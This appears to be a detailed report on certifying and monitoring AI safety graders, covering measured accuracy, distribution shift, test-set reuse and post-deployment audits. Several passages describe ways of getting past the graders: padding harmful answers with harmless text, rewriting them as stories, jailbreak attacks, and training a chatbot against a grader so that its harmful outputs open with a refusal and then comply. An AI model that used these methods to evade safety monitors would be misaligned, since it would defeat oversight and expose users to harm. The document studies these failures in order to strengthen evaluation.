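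Errors in the reference labels could explain some of the medical pattern. Such errors lower apparent sensitivity most when the base rate is low, as the earlier example of a perfect grader showed, and lower apparent specificity most when it is high. Murad and colleagues list imperfect reference tests among the possible explanations. Only seven of the 92 reviews they drew on had compared subgroups by prevalence, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect is real.

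### A sepsis alarm outside its developer's tests

Epic Systems, a medical records software company, sells a tool to hospitals that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that the tool scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found a value of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. At the cut-off the researchers examined, the tool raised an alert for 18% of patients but missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

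A different base rate can't by itself explain the drop, because the area under the curve compares sick patients with healthy ones regardless of how many there are of each. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, who attributes the drop to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated each one to when a clinician intervened. Its tool therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at about the time they recognised it. Singh's team used clinical criteria and ignored any alert that came after a clinician had acted. He considers Epic's definition wrong, but not its analysis.

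A developer of safety graders could make the same mistake by assuming that every answer moderators removed was harmful and every other answer was safe. The grader might then reproduce the moderators' decisions very well, including their oversights.

Later studies broadly confirm the Michigan result. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled results for the sepsis tool from 11 sites and got 0.65, with single sites ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. Two other Epic tools also fell short of the developer's figures. However, a tool that predicts patient deterioration scored 0.79, close to the 0.80 that Epic's own figures imply. So a developer's figures can hold up elsewhere, but nobody could have known which ones would without testing them.

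Epic has since rebuilt the sepsis tool, and hospitals can now tune it to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version at four health systems and found areas under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, much better than before. But the cut-off that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Local tuning may explain some of that difference. Michigan would still have caught fewer than 60% of its cases if it had used Emory's cut-off. A grader's cut-off may carry over just as badly, even where the grader still ranks outputs well.

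### The same content in another style

Case types can differ in style as well as subject. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 50 harmful and 50 safe responses from a public benchmark and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, as news and as stories. People then labelled the rewritten responses without seeing the original labels, and agreed with those labels at least 99% of the time. The content was therefore about as harmful as before, but some of the graders missed much more of it:

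| Share of harmful responses missed | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

The HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose the most, by 24 percentage points on stories. It missed 18 of 50 harmful responses instead of 6, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. WildGuard's misses rose from 1 to 6, which is weaker evidence. Llama Guard did not miss more harmful responses in stories, but it wrongly flagged 18% of safe stories, up from 12%.

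If 70% of the harmful outputs in a deployment were stories and the rest resembled the original responses, the HarmBench classifier would have a sensitivity of about 71%. A certificate based on the original responses would list its sensitivity as 88%. An app that lets users write fiction with a chatbot could easily have such a mix.

A developer can cause this kind of shift by changing the model, even if users' prompts stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which presents a method for calibrating graders, points out that a new model can answer identical prompts in a different style or at greater length, and that the grader's errors may depend on both. The mix of case types then changes, but an evaluator who looks only at the prompts won't see it. Fiedler's biology example, in which one grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's, is probably a case of this.

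Eiras and colleagues also deliberately added harmless text to harmful responses. This made WildGuard, the most accurate of the four graders on the original cases, miss all 50 harmful responses. The HarmBench classifier missed no more than before under one version of this attack and twice as many under another. Accuracy on ordinary cases therefore did not predict accuracy under attack. Attackers can also look for the type of case that a grader handles worst and send only that, so in the earlier example the relevant sensitivity is 60%, not the average of 77%.

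### A study that found graders near chance

Schwinn and colleagues (2026) tested graders under attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They put 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four models in five ways, from asking directly to several kinds of automated attack. People labelled 6,642 of the responses. Four graders that researchers commonly use then judged a subset of 2,746, half of them harmful, and were right about 51% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

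On a balanced set, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so an accuracy of 51% to 59% corresponds to a Youden's index of 0.02 to 0.18. Moving the cut-off wouldn't have helped much. For one of the graders, the area under the ROC curve on one model's responses ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

These figures don't estimate the graders' accuracy over all outputs, because Schwinn and colleagues had people label only the responses that another grader, StrongREJECT, had flagged. Most attack attempts fail and produce an obvious refusal, so labelling everything would have used up their budget on easy cases. But without those cases, the only safe responses left are ones that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged. This is related to verification bias, except that a different grader selected the responses.

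The choice of test responses can greatly change a grader's measured accuracy, as an invented example shows. A first grader flags 1,000 of 10,000 responses, and 220 of those are harmful. Another 30 harmful responses are among the 9,000 it passes. A second grader correctly classifies 55% of the harmful responses and 55% of the safe responses in the flagged group, and it passes 99% of the safe responses in the unflagged group. An evaluator who looks only at the flagged responses would measure the second grader's specificity as 55%. Over all 10,000 responses, its specificity is 95% and its overall accuracy is about 94%.

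Its sensitivity hardly improves, though. It catches 121 of the 220 harmful responses that the first grader flagged, so its sensitivity over all 250 is between 48% and 60%, depending on how it handles the other 30. If StrongREJECT missed little harm, the low accuracy in the study may therefore be better evidence about the graders' sensitivity in general than about their specificity. Nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT passed, so the amount of harm it missed is unknown.

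The paper's description of its data also contains an error. It gives 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The counts add up to 6,642, but the percentages are the wrong way round. The counts are more likely to be right, because the paper also reports that there were fewer responses at each step up its five-point scale of harm. The top three points count as harmful, so under that pattern harmful responses can't make up more than 60%. About 22% of the responses were harmful, which means that nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's flags in this sample were false alarms. (The paper also gives the number of labels once as 6,442, and the graders' average accuracy as both 57% and 53%.)

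Some of the disagreement may come from different meanings of "harmful". The labellers judged whether the model was trying to comply with the request, even if its instructions would never have worked. A grader with a policy about real-world danger could reasonably pass a response with unworkable instructions. Labelling mistakes are a less likely explanation, since a check of 90 of the contractors' assignments found 95% agreement on whether a response was harmful.

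The study is good evidence on two narrower questions, which are whether a second grader can sort the first one's correct flags from its false alarms and whether graders make the same errors. On these attacks, the four graders could barely sort the flags, and they shared many errors. When three graders all misjudged a response, the fourth was right at most 30% of the time, far below its usual rate. An operator who adds a second grader to review flags should therefore test it on flagged outputs, where it may be much less accurate than its certified rate.

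Grader errors can also make attacks look more successful than they are. Researchers usually count an attack as successful if the grader flags even one of the resulting responses. One attack in the study makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. If a grader wrongly flags one safe response in 1,000, then 10,000 attempts would produce about ten false alarms, even against a model that never gives a harmful answer. When Schwinn and colleagues corrected for false alarms in one comparison, this attack went from the most successful to the least.

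They also propose a more reliable benchmark, consisting of the 41 requests out of 100 on which the graders did best. Average accuracy on those was 70%. This benchmark may help researchers compare attacks, but it would be the wrong test set for a certificate, because it leaves out cases that graders can't judge but would still face in deployment.

### A requirement for each case type

The simplest protection against a change in the mix of cases is to require a minimum sensitivity for every case type. If each type reaches 80%, the overall figure can't fall below 80%, because it is an average of the types. This holds even if an attacker concentrates on the weakest type. The grader in the first example would fail this requirement on two of its three types.

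This approach requires more harmful cases, since each type needs its own test. An operator who can roughly predict the deployment may need a guarantee only for the mixes they expect. Suppose openly dangerous instructions will make up at least 30% of the harmful outputs, and agents' logs at most 40%. The worst mix within these limits is 30% dangerous instructions, 30% calm bad advice and 40% logs, which gives a sensitivity of 73.5%. A certificate could state that figure along with the limits it depends on.

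Minimums for each type protect against changes in the mix of types, but not against changes in the mix of cases within a type. If the grader catches 90% of bad advice about doses and 50% of bad advice about strokes, a test with equal numbers of both gives 70% for the type "bad advice in a calm tone". In a deployment where most of the bad advice is about strokes, the true figure would be closer to 50%. Murad and colleagues recommend that medical researchers plan separate analyses by severity when the spectrum of disease varies widely. For graders, the evidence above suggests dividing cases by style and by the model that wrote them, as well as by subject and language. Every division makes the groups smaller, so evaluators will have to limit themselves to the divisions they expect to make a large difference.

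### Reweighting the test results

An evaluator who knows the mix of case types in deployment can put it into the formula for overall sensitivity, along with the sensitivities from the test. This is equivalent to weighting each test case by its type's share in deployment divided by that type's share in the test. In the first example, the weights are 0.5 for dangerous instructions, 2 for calm bad advice and 6 for agents' logs.

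Large weights make the result less precise. If the test set has 200 harmful cases, only ten are agents' logs and each counts six times, so the standard error of the sensitivity rises from about 2 percentage points to 5.3. The reweighted estimate of 77% is then about as precise as one from 62 harmful cases drawn at random from the deployment. An evaluator who had expected this mix could have divided the 200 cases into groups of 47, 74 and 79, which would have reduced the standard error to 2.6 points.

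Operators can easily see what share of their traffic is about medicine or comes from agents, but the formula uses each type's share of the harmful outputs, which can be hard to find out. Suppose the three types make up 70%, 20% and 10% of traffic, and 0.5%, 2% and 5% of their outputs are harmful. Agents' logs then make up 10% of the traffic but 40% of the harmful outputs. Weighting by traffic would give a sensitivity of 86.5% instead of the correct 73%. The evaluator therefore also needs an estimate of the base rate within each type.

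*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which examines whether graders stay calibrated across subject areas, states two conditions for this kind of reweighting. A given case must be as likely to be harmful in deployment as in the test, which rules out a change of policy. The test set must also cover every type of case that occurs in deployment, because a type with no test cases can't be reweighted. The paper also cautions that a mismatch between reweighted results and deployment results doesn't by itself prove that the meaning of "harmful" has changed, because the weights may be bad.

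### A labelled sample from the deployment

Evaluators can avoid guessing the mix of output types if they draw outputs at random from the deployment and have people label them. The sample will contain each type in roughly its true proportion, including types that nobody thought of. Wong et al. and Patel et al. both recommend that hospitals do this before they rely on Epic's tools. If the grader is used as a gate, the sample has to include the outputs it blocked.

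A sample of 1,000 outputs will show whether specificity has carried over, but at a base rate of 1% it contains only about ten harmful outputs. A grader whose sensitivity had fallen from 89.5% to 77% would still catch at least nine of ten harmful outputs 29% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, an evaluator needs nearly 50 harmful outputs, which means labelling about 5,000 outputs. Sampling by the grader's verdict reduces the labelling, but as explained earlier, the number of misses that reviewers find still limits the precision of the sensitivity estimate.

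*Causal Judge Evaluation* uses the local sample to test whether an old calibration still applies. For each new system, the evaluator predicts the human scores from the grader's scores and checks whether the average prediction error is zero. If it isn't, the evaluator has to recalibrate or stop claiming to know the system's level of performance. This test suits a grader used as an instrument but is a weak check on one used as a gate, because misses and false alarms can cancel out in the average.

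Finding no significant difference doesn't prove that accuracy has carried over. In Fiedler's study, a grader marking answers to mathematics questions had a Youden's index of 0.40 for Gemma's answers and 0.52 for Qwen's. The 95% interval for the difference just included zero, so an evaluator might have thought it safe to use one set of error rates for both. Doing so made Gemma appear 9 percentage points less accurate than Qwen (interval 3 to 16), when the two were within half a point of each other. Fiedler therefore treats an interval that includes zero as necessary for sharing error rates but not sufficient. A certifier could go further and require new evidence, from local cases, that the grader meets the requirement, with the same burden of proof as in the original test.

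### Case types that nobody tested

Before launch there is no deployment to sample, and some harmful outputs will be of types missing from the test set. It is still possible to calculate how bad the result could be. If a share $u$ of the harmful outputs belongs to untested types, and the grader catches none of those, then

$$Se \ge (1-u)\, Se_{\text{tested}}$$

where $Se_{\text{tested}}$ is the sensitivity on the tested types, in the proportions in which they occur in deployment. With a sensitivity of 95% on tested types and 20% of harmful outputs untested, the guarantee is only 76%.

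| Share of harmful outputs of untested types | Guaranteed sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 1% | 94% |
| 5% | 90% |
| 10% | 85.5% |
| 20% | 76% |

A better grader can't fully make up for the gap in testing. If 20% of harmful outputs are of untested types, the guaranteed sensitivity is at most 80%, even if the grader catches every harmful output of the tested types. Specificity is limited in the same way. If 5% of safe outputs are of untested types, a tested specificity of 99% guarantees only about 94% overall, so the gate might block about 6% of safe outputs rather than the certified 1%.

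Some graders have come close to the worst-case assumption that a grader catches nothing. *AgentDoG* (2026), which presents a grader for AI agents, reports that ShieldGemma's sensitivity was below 10% on records of agents at work. Developers had trained many such classifiers mainly on single prompts and short conversations. ShieldGemma caught half of the harmful chat responses in tests by Eiras and colleagues, so a buyer who relied on chat results would have expected it to catch far more. WildGuard caught nothing once Eiras and colleagues had added harmless text.

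General-purpose language models did much better than the specialised classifiers on the agent records in *AgentDoG*, so zero will often be too low for them. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) also found that several strong classifiers carried over poorly to agents, and that training one on agent cases improved it substantially. This is encouraging for developers, who can turn an untested type into a tested one by collecting and labelling the cases.

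The weak point of the bound is $u$, which is a guess before launch, and a developer who wants a certificate has a reason to guess low. After launch, an evaluator can estimate $u$ only by collecting harmful outputs from the deployment, and it is better to use those outputs to measure the grader's sensitivity directly. The bound is therefore most useful for deciding whether to launch, and for showing how little a high score on familiar cases guarantees when a system is about to do something new.

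An operator can also keep $u$ small by limiting what the certificate covers. If the test set contained only chat replies, the certificate can exclude agents, and the operator can send agents' actions to a human reviewer instead of the grader. This works for differences that software can reliably recognise, such as the language of a reply or whether a tool was used. It doesn't work for a calm, plausible answer about a medical condition that nobody thought to include in the test set, because that answer looks like the other chat replies.

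## Keeping a certificate valid after changes

A grader's accuracy figures hold only for the settings, cases and systems used in the test, so the certificate has to record all of these along with the grader itself. A certificate that covers only chat replies offers no protection if the operator later uses the grader on an agent, or if the vendor replaces the grader's underlying model without notice.

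| What to record | Why the figures depend on it |
|---|---|
| Grader version | A vendor can change the model and keep the name |
| Prompt | New wording can trade misses for false alarms |
| Cut-off | The same scores can give different verdicts |
| Definition of harm | It decides which labels are right |
| Case types and languages | Sensitivity can differ widely between them |
| Kinds of system graded | Each has its own style and typical failures |

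Small changes to a prompt can greatly change a judge's verdicts. When Dussert reordered the questions given to small judge models, one model's agreement with the annotations on data privacy fell from 77.5% to 52.5%, though on only ten cases. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of judges that check AI-written clinical notes, an optimiser rewrote the judge's prompt in three separate campaigns. The new prompts changed the balance between misses and false alarms but didn't make the judge better at noticing omissions.

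### Full retests and equivalence tests

Repeating the whole certification after every small update would be slow and expensive. Makers of medical AI have the same problem, and the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, with a later version dated August 2025) describes how they can avoid it. Along with the device, the manufacturer submits a plan that lists the specific changes it intends to make, the test and pass mark for each, and the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. If a change fails its test, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change.

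One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when a hospital patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. A retrained version that meets this condition can go to hospitals without a new submission. A version that also predicts instability needs a new submission, because the plan didn't cover that claim. In another example, the plan covered the change, but the manufacturer needs a new submission because it had to use a different reference standard from the one it had promised.

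A plan for a grader could sort changes like this:

| Change | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Minor model update, retraining on more data or reworded prompt | Equivalence test |
| Lower cut-off | Specificity only, since sensitivity cannot fall |
| Higher cut-off | Sensitivity only, since specificity cannot fall |
| New version of the system graded | Fresh labelled sample from that system |
| Additional language or case type | Full test on the addition |
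| New kind of system, such as agents | Full retest |
| Different grader model | Full retest |
| New definition of harm | New labels for affected cases, then a full retest |

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, make a similar distinction for graders that developers use in training. A replacement grader goes through every stage of their checks, while an updated one repeats only some stages. When Jev, a commercial grader, was updated to a new version, they rescored 4,324 stored items for 14 US cents. The two versions agreed on at least 98.2% of the items in each dataset.

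High agreement can hide many misses, so an equivalence test for sensitivity should run both versions on the same harmful cases. Sensitivity can't fall by more than the share of those cases that the old version catches and the new one misses. By the zero-miss rule, if the new version loses none of 99 harmful cases, the evaluator can be 95% confident that sensitivity has fallen by no more than three percentage points. A margin of five points needs 59 cases, compared with 179 for the full test described earlier, for a grader with 95% sensitivity and a requirement of 90%. The smaller test is still strict. A version that loses 1% of harmful cases and gains another 1% has the same sensitivity as the old one, but would pass the 99-case test only 37% of the time.

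An updated grader should always be compared with the certified version. If each update is compared only with its predecessor and is allowed to lose three percentage points, five updates could lower sensitivity from 95% to 80% without failing a test. The FDA recommends comparing each new version of a device with both the original and the latest version.

### Passing by luck

Suppose the requirement is 95% sensitivity, and the test is 59 harmful cases with no misses. A developer submits one version after another, none of them good enough, until one passes. If the versions make errors independently, the chance that at least one passes is:

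| Attempts | All versions 90% sensitive | All 93% | All 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.4% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 2% | 13% | 39% |
| 50 | 10% | 50% | 92% |
| 100 | 18% | 75% | 99% |

Shared errors slow this down, as they did for the 20 graders in the earlier example, but feedback speeds it up. A grader with 90% sensitivity misses about six of the 59 cases. If the certifier reveals which six, the developer can add them to the prompt as examples and pass on the second attempt, even if the grader has not improved on any other case.

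An attacker who sees only overall scores can still overfit an evaluation set. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) simulated such an attacker with 8,000 queries against a set of 200 items, and the attacker overfit the set in all 20 runs. The attack never succeeded when the evaluator rounded the scores or scored each query on a fresh subsample.

Evidence from ordinary machine learning is more reassuring. Researchers have reused the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images, for years. Models score lower on newly built versions of both, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) cites findings that the drop is largely due to a shift in the images rather than overfitting to the old test sets. However, those sets contain thousands of images, while a grader's test may have only 59 harmful cases. The ARC Prize, a reasoning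 contest for AI systems, is a closer comparison. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the contest's organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024 and acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

### Sealed, refreshed and single-use test sets

With a sealed test set, the certifier keeps the cases, runs the grader itself and tells the developer only "pass" or "fail". The set can then be reused with only a small statistical correction. If the developer stops at the first pass, all it can learn before its tenth attempt is that the first nine failed. There are therefore only ten versions it could submit, and the contents of the test set affect them in no other way. A Bonferroni correction for ten tests then keeps the total risk of false certification at 5%.

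| Attempts allowed | Harmful cases needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59 |
| 10 | 104 |
| 100 | 149 |

However, good graders fail the 104-case test more often. A grader with 99% sensitivity passes it only 35% of the time, compared with 55% for the 59-case test.

Updates after certification need a larger correction, because each could follow any sequence of passes and failures by earlier updates. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), which has several FDA co-authors, describes the possibilities as a branching tree. Ten updates give 1,023 possible tests, and a zero-miss test that allows for all of them needs 194 harmful cases. This correction is stricter than necessary because successive versions tend to be similar. The paper's refinements account for this similarity and also pass the error allowance of each approved change on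 to later tests. In its experiments, they approved substantially more good changes.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested the same principle on an AI agent that repeatedly revised a classifier of forest types. Each run had 200 rounds with up to eight proposals per round, all judged on one evaluation set. Under other acceptance rules, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes weren't real improvements. When the agent was told only whether each proposal was accepted, and one error budget covered the whole run, every accepted change was a real improvement and the final classifiers were about as good as under the other rules. The evaluation sets had 2,000 or 10,000 items, so a certifier with a few hundred harmful cases would detect only much larger improvements.

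Detailed feedback weakens this protection. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) shows that when a benchmark reports the best result so far on a few criteria, the size it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. With somewhat more criteria, it can grow with the square root of that number. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten. This is awkward for a certifier because readers of a certificate need the counts for each category of harm. One solution is to publish the counts and then retire the cases.

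Refreshing means replacing some or all of the cases between tests. It also keeps the test set in line with current traffic, which sealing alone doesn't do. A single-use set is the safest choice and needs no correction for earlier attempts, but at a base rate of 1% each set requires about 5,900 random labels. A certifier could reasonably use fresh cases for full certification and a sealed set for equivalence tests.

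The FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* describes another remedy, a method called Thresholdout that limits what each test reveals. Thresholdout reduced score inflation in the agency's experiments but made the estimates less certain.

### Training a system against a known grader

Keeping the test cases secret doesn't help if a chatbot's developer can use the grader itself. Suppose a chatbot produces 1,000 harmful outputs a week and the grader catches 950. The developer trains the chatbot to avoid flags, which removes 90% of the harmful outputs the grader would catch and none of those it would miss. The grader now catches 95 outputs and misses 50. The chatbot is much safer, but the grader's sensitivity has fallen from 95% to 66%, and the drop in the share of outputs flagged overstates the improvement.

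Choosing between systems can have the same effect without any training. If two chatbots each fail 2% of the time, and the grader catches 95% of the first one's failures and 60% of the second's, the flagged failure rates will be 1.9% and 1.2%. A developer who chooses the second because it looks better will have chosen the system on which the grader is less accurate at catching failures.

Lee, Moon and colleagues measured something like this in November 2026. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small chatbot model, to get low harm scores from WildGuard, one of the classifiers in the writing-style comparison above. A second classifier, Qwen3Guard, supplied the reference labels.

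| Responses to harmful prompts | First 50 training steps | Steps 150 to 299 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, by Qwen3Guard's labels | 8.8% | 0.4% |
| Harmful and confidently passed by WildGuard | 0.27% | 0.21% |
| Share of the harm confidently passed | 3.1% | 55.2% |

WildGuard's sensitivity by these labels was at most 97% early on and at most 45% later, although nobody had changed it. In a second run, the share of harm it passed with high confidence rose from 1.5% to 33%.

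But errors in the reference labels could produce nearly the same figures. If Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged a constant 0.2% of responses, those false alarms would be a tiny part of the apparent harm at first and about half of it later. With a different reference model, gpt-oss-120b, the share of responses that were labeled harmful but confidently passed rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in the first run, which a constant error rate can't explain. Most of these responses began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. However, no human reviewed the WildGuard runs. In related runs with Jev, people reviewed 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, and judged only 13.3% of them harmful. The direction of the effect is therefore believable, but its size is uncertain.

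The form of the reward also mattered. When the reward was Jev's yes-or-no verdict instead of its probability, confidently passed harm rose from 2.4% to 3.9% in one run and from 2.0% to 3.7% in the other, again by Qwen3Guard's labels. The models still improved on HarmBench, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have missed the problem.

A certified sensitivity can't predict how badly this will go. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) found that the first loophole a system exploits depends on both how often the system already produces a pattern and how often the judge accepts it. Combining the two identified the first loophole in all 12 main runs where one emerged, compared with six for the judge's false acceptance rate alone.

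Training against one grader and certifying with another gives less protection than it seems to, because both graders can miss the same harmful responses. In offline tests, Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the 30 harmful responses that Jev confidently passed. If the two graders' errors were independent, it would have missed about three. A certificate should therefore disclose whether the developer trained or selected the system against the grader. If the developer did, the grader's old sensitivity figure no longer applies, and the evaluator needs human labels on the new system's outputs.

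### A continuing audit

Rerunning the grader on stored cases shows whether the grader itself has changed. An operator can do this every day because it needs no new labels. This check doesn't cover new traffic, so the operator also needs to sample real outputs regularly and have people label them.

Suppose the certified sensitivity is 95% and the operator wants to detect a fall to 85%. If the gate handles a million outputs a month and 1% are harmful, that fall would mean it lets through 1,500 harmful outputs a month instead of 500. An audit with 45 harmful cases that raises an alarm at the fifth miss would detect the fall 83% of the time. If sensitivity were still 95%, it would raise a false alarm 7% of the time. To keep false alarms below 5% with a similar chance of detecting the fall, the audit needs 52 harmful cases and an alarm at the sixth miss.

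At a base rate of 1%, finding 45 harmful cases requires labeling about 4,500 random cases, which takes 150 hours at two minutes each. A quarterly audit with a 7% false alarm rate would raise at least one false alarm in about one year in four, so an alarm should first lead to a larger sample, with suspension only if that sample confirms the fall. An operator who wants to monitor the results continuously needs one of the sequential tests described earlier.

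Sampling by verdict barely reduces this work. A fall in sensitivity produces extra misses among the passed outputs, which make up about 97% of traffic if specificity is 98%. To find as many misses as the random sample would, reviewers need to label about 4,400 passed outputs. They also need to label some flagged outputs, because otherwise a rise in the base rate could look like a fall in sensitivity.

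Sampling by the grader's scores can reduce the number of labels much further. If 80% of misses are among the highest-scoring 5% of passed outputs, about 270 labels from that group would be roughly as informative as the 4,400. But this audit would overlook harmful outputs that the grader confidently passes, which are the kind that training against the grader tends to leave behind. Lee, Moon and colleagues also found that a stronger model cannot replace human labelers here. Of ten responses that Jev confidently passed but whose final human label was "harmful", Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each flagged at most one. (The two annotators often disagreed, and none of the ten was labeled "harmful" by both.) The audit therefore also needs labels for a random sample of the other passed outputs, as in the earlier example of sampling by score.

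The operator should decide in advance what happens after a confirmed alarm. The FDA asks manufacturers whether they have criteria for rolling a device back to an earlier version. Rolling back the grader works if an update to it caused the fall in performance. If the traffic has changed, the earlier version may do no better. The operator will then have to lower the cut-off, send more outputs to human reviewers or withdraw the certificate for the affected cases.

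### A proposal for runtime monitoring

In May 2026, Dussert published a framework meant to replace one-off approval with continuous monitoring, in which judge models score responses as they appear. A new model starts in a test zone, where the judges score it on a synthetic benchmark. If its scores are high enough, a person decides whether to admit it to production. The judges keep scoring its responses in production, and if its score falls below a threshold, the software suspends it until someone re-evaluates it. When the judges disagree strongly about a response, a person is supposed to decide instead of the judges taking a vote.

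The idea suits the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk as a "continuous iterative process". But Dussert acknowledges that nobody has validated the drift detection on production data. The evidence on the judges comes from 49 labelled cases, at most ten per criterion, and Dussert puts the uncertainty for each criterion at around 30 percentage points either way. The best judge reached 69.1% agreement, just below the 70% that Dussert requires of a reliable judge.

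The design also has a gap, because the software tracks the scores that the judges give a model but not whether the judges are still accurate. If a new version of the model produces harm that the judges can't detect, its score stays high or even rises. One of the optional routing rules favours models whose scores are improving, so it could send more traffic to a model that has learned to get high scores from the judges. Having people regularly label a random sample of production responses, including high-scoring ones, would close much of this gap.
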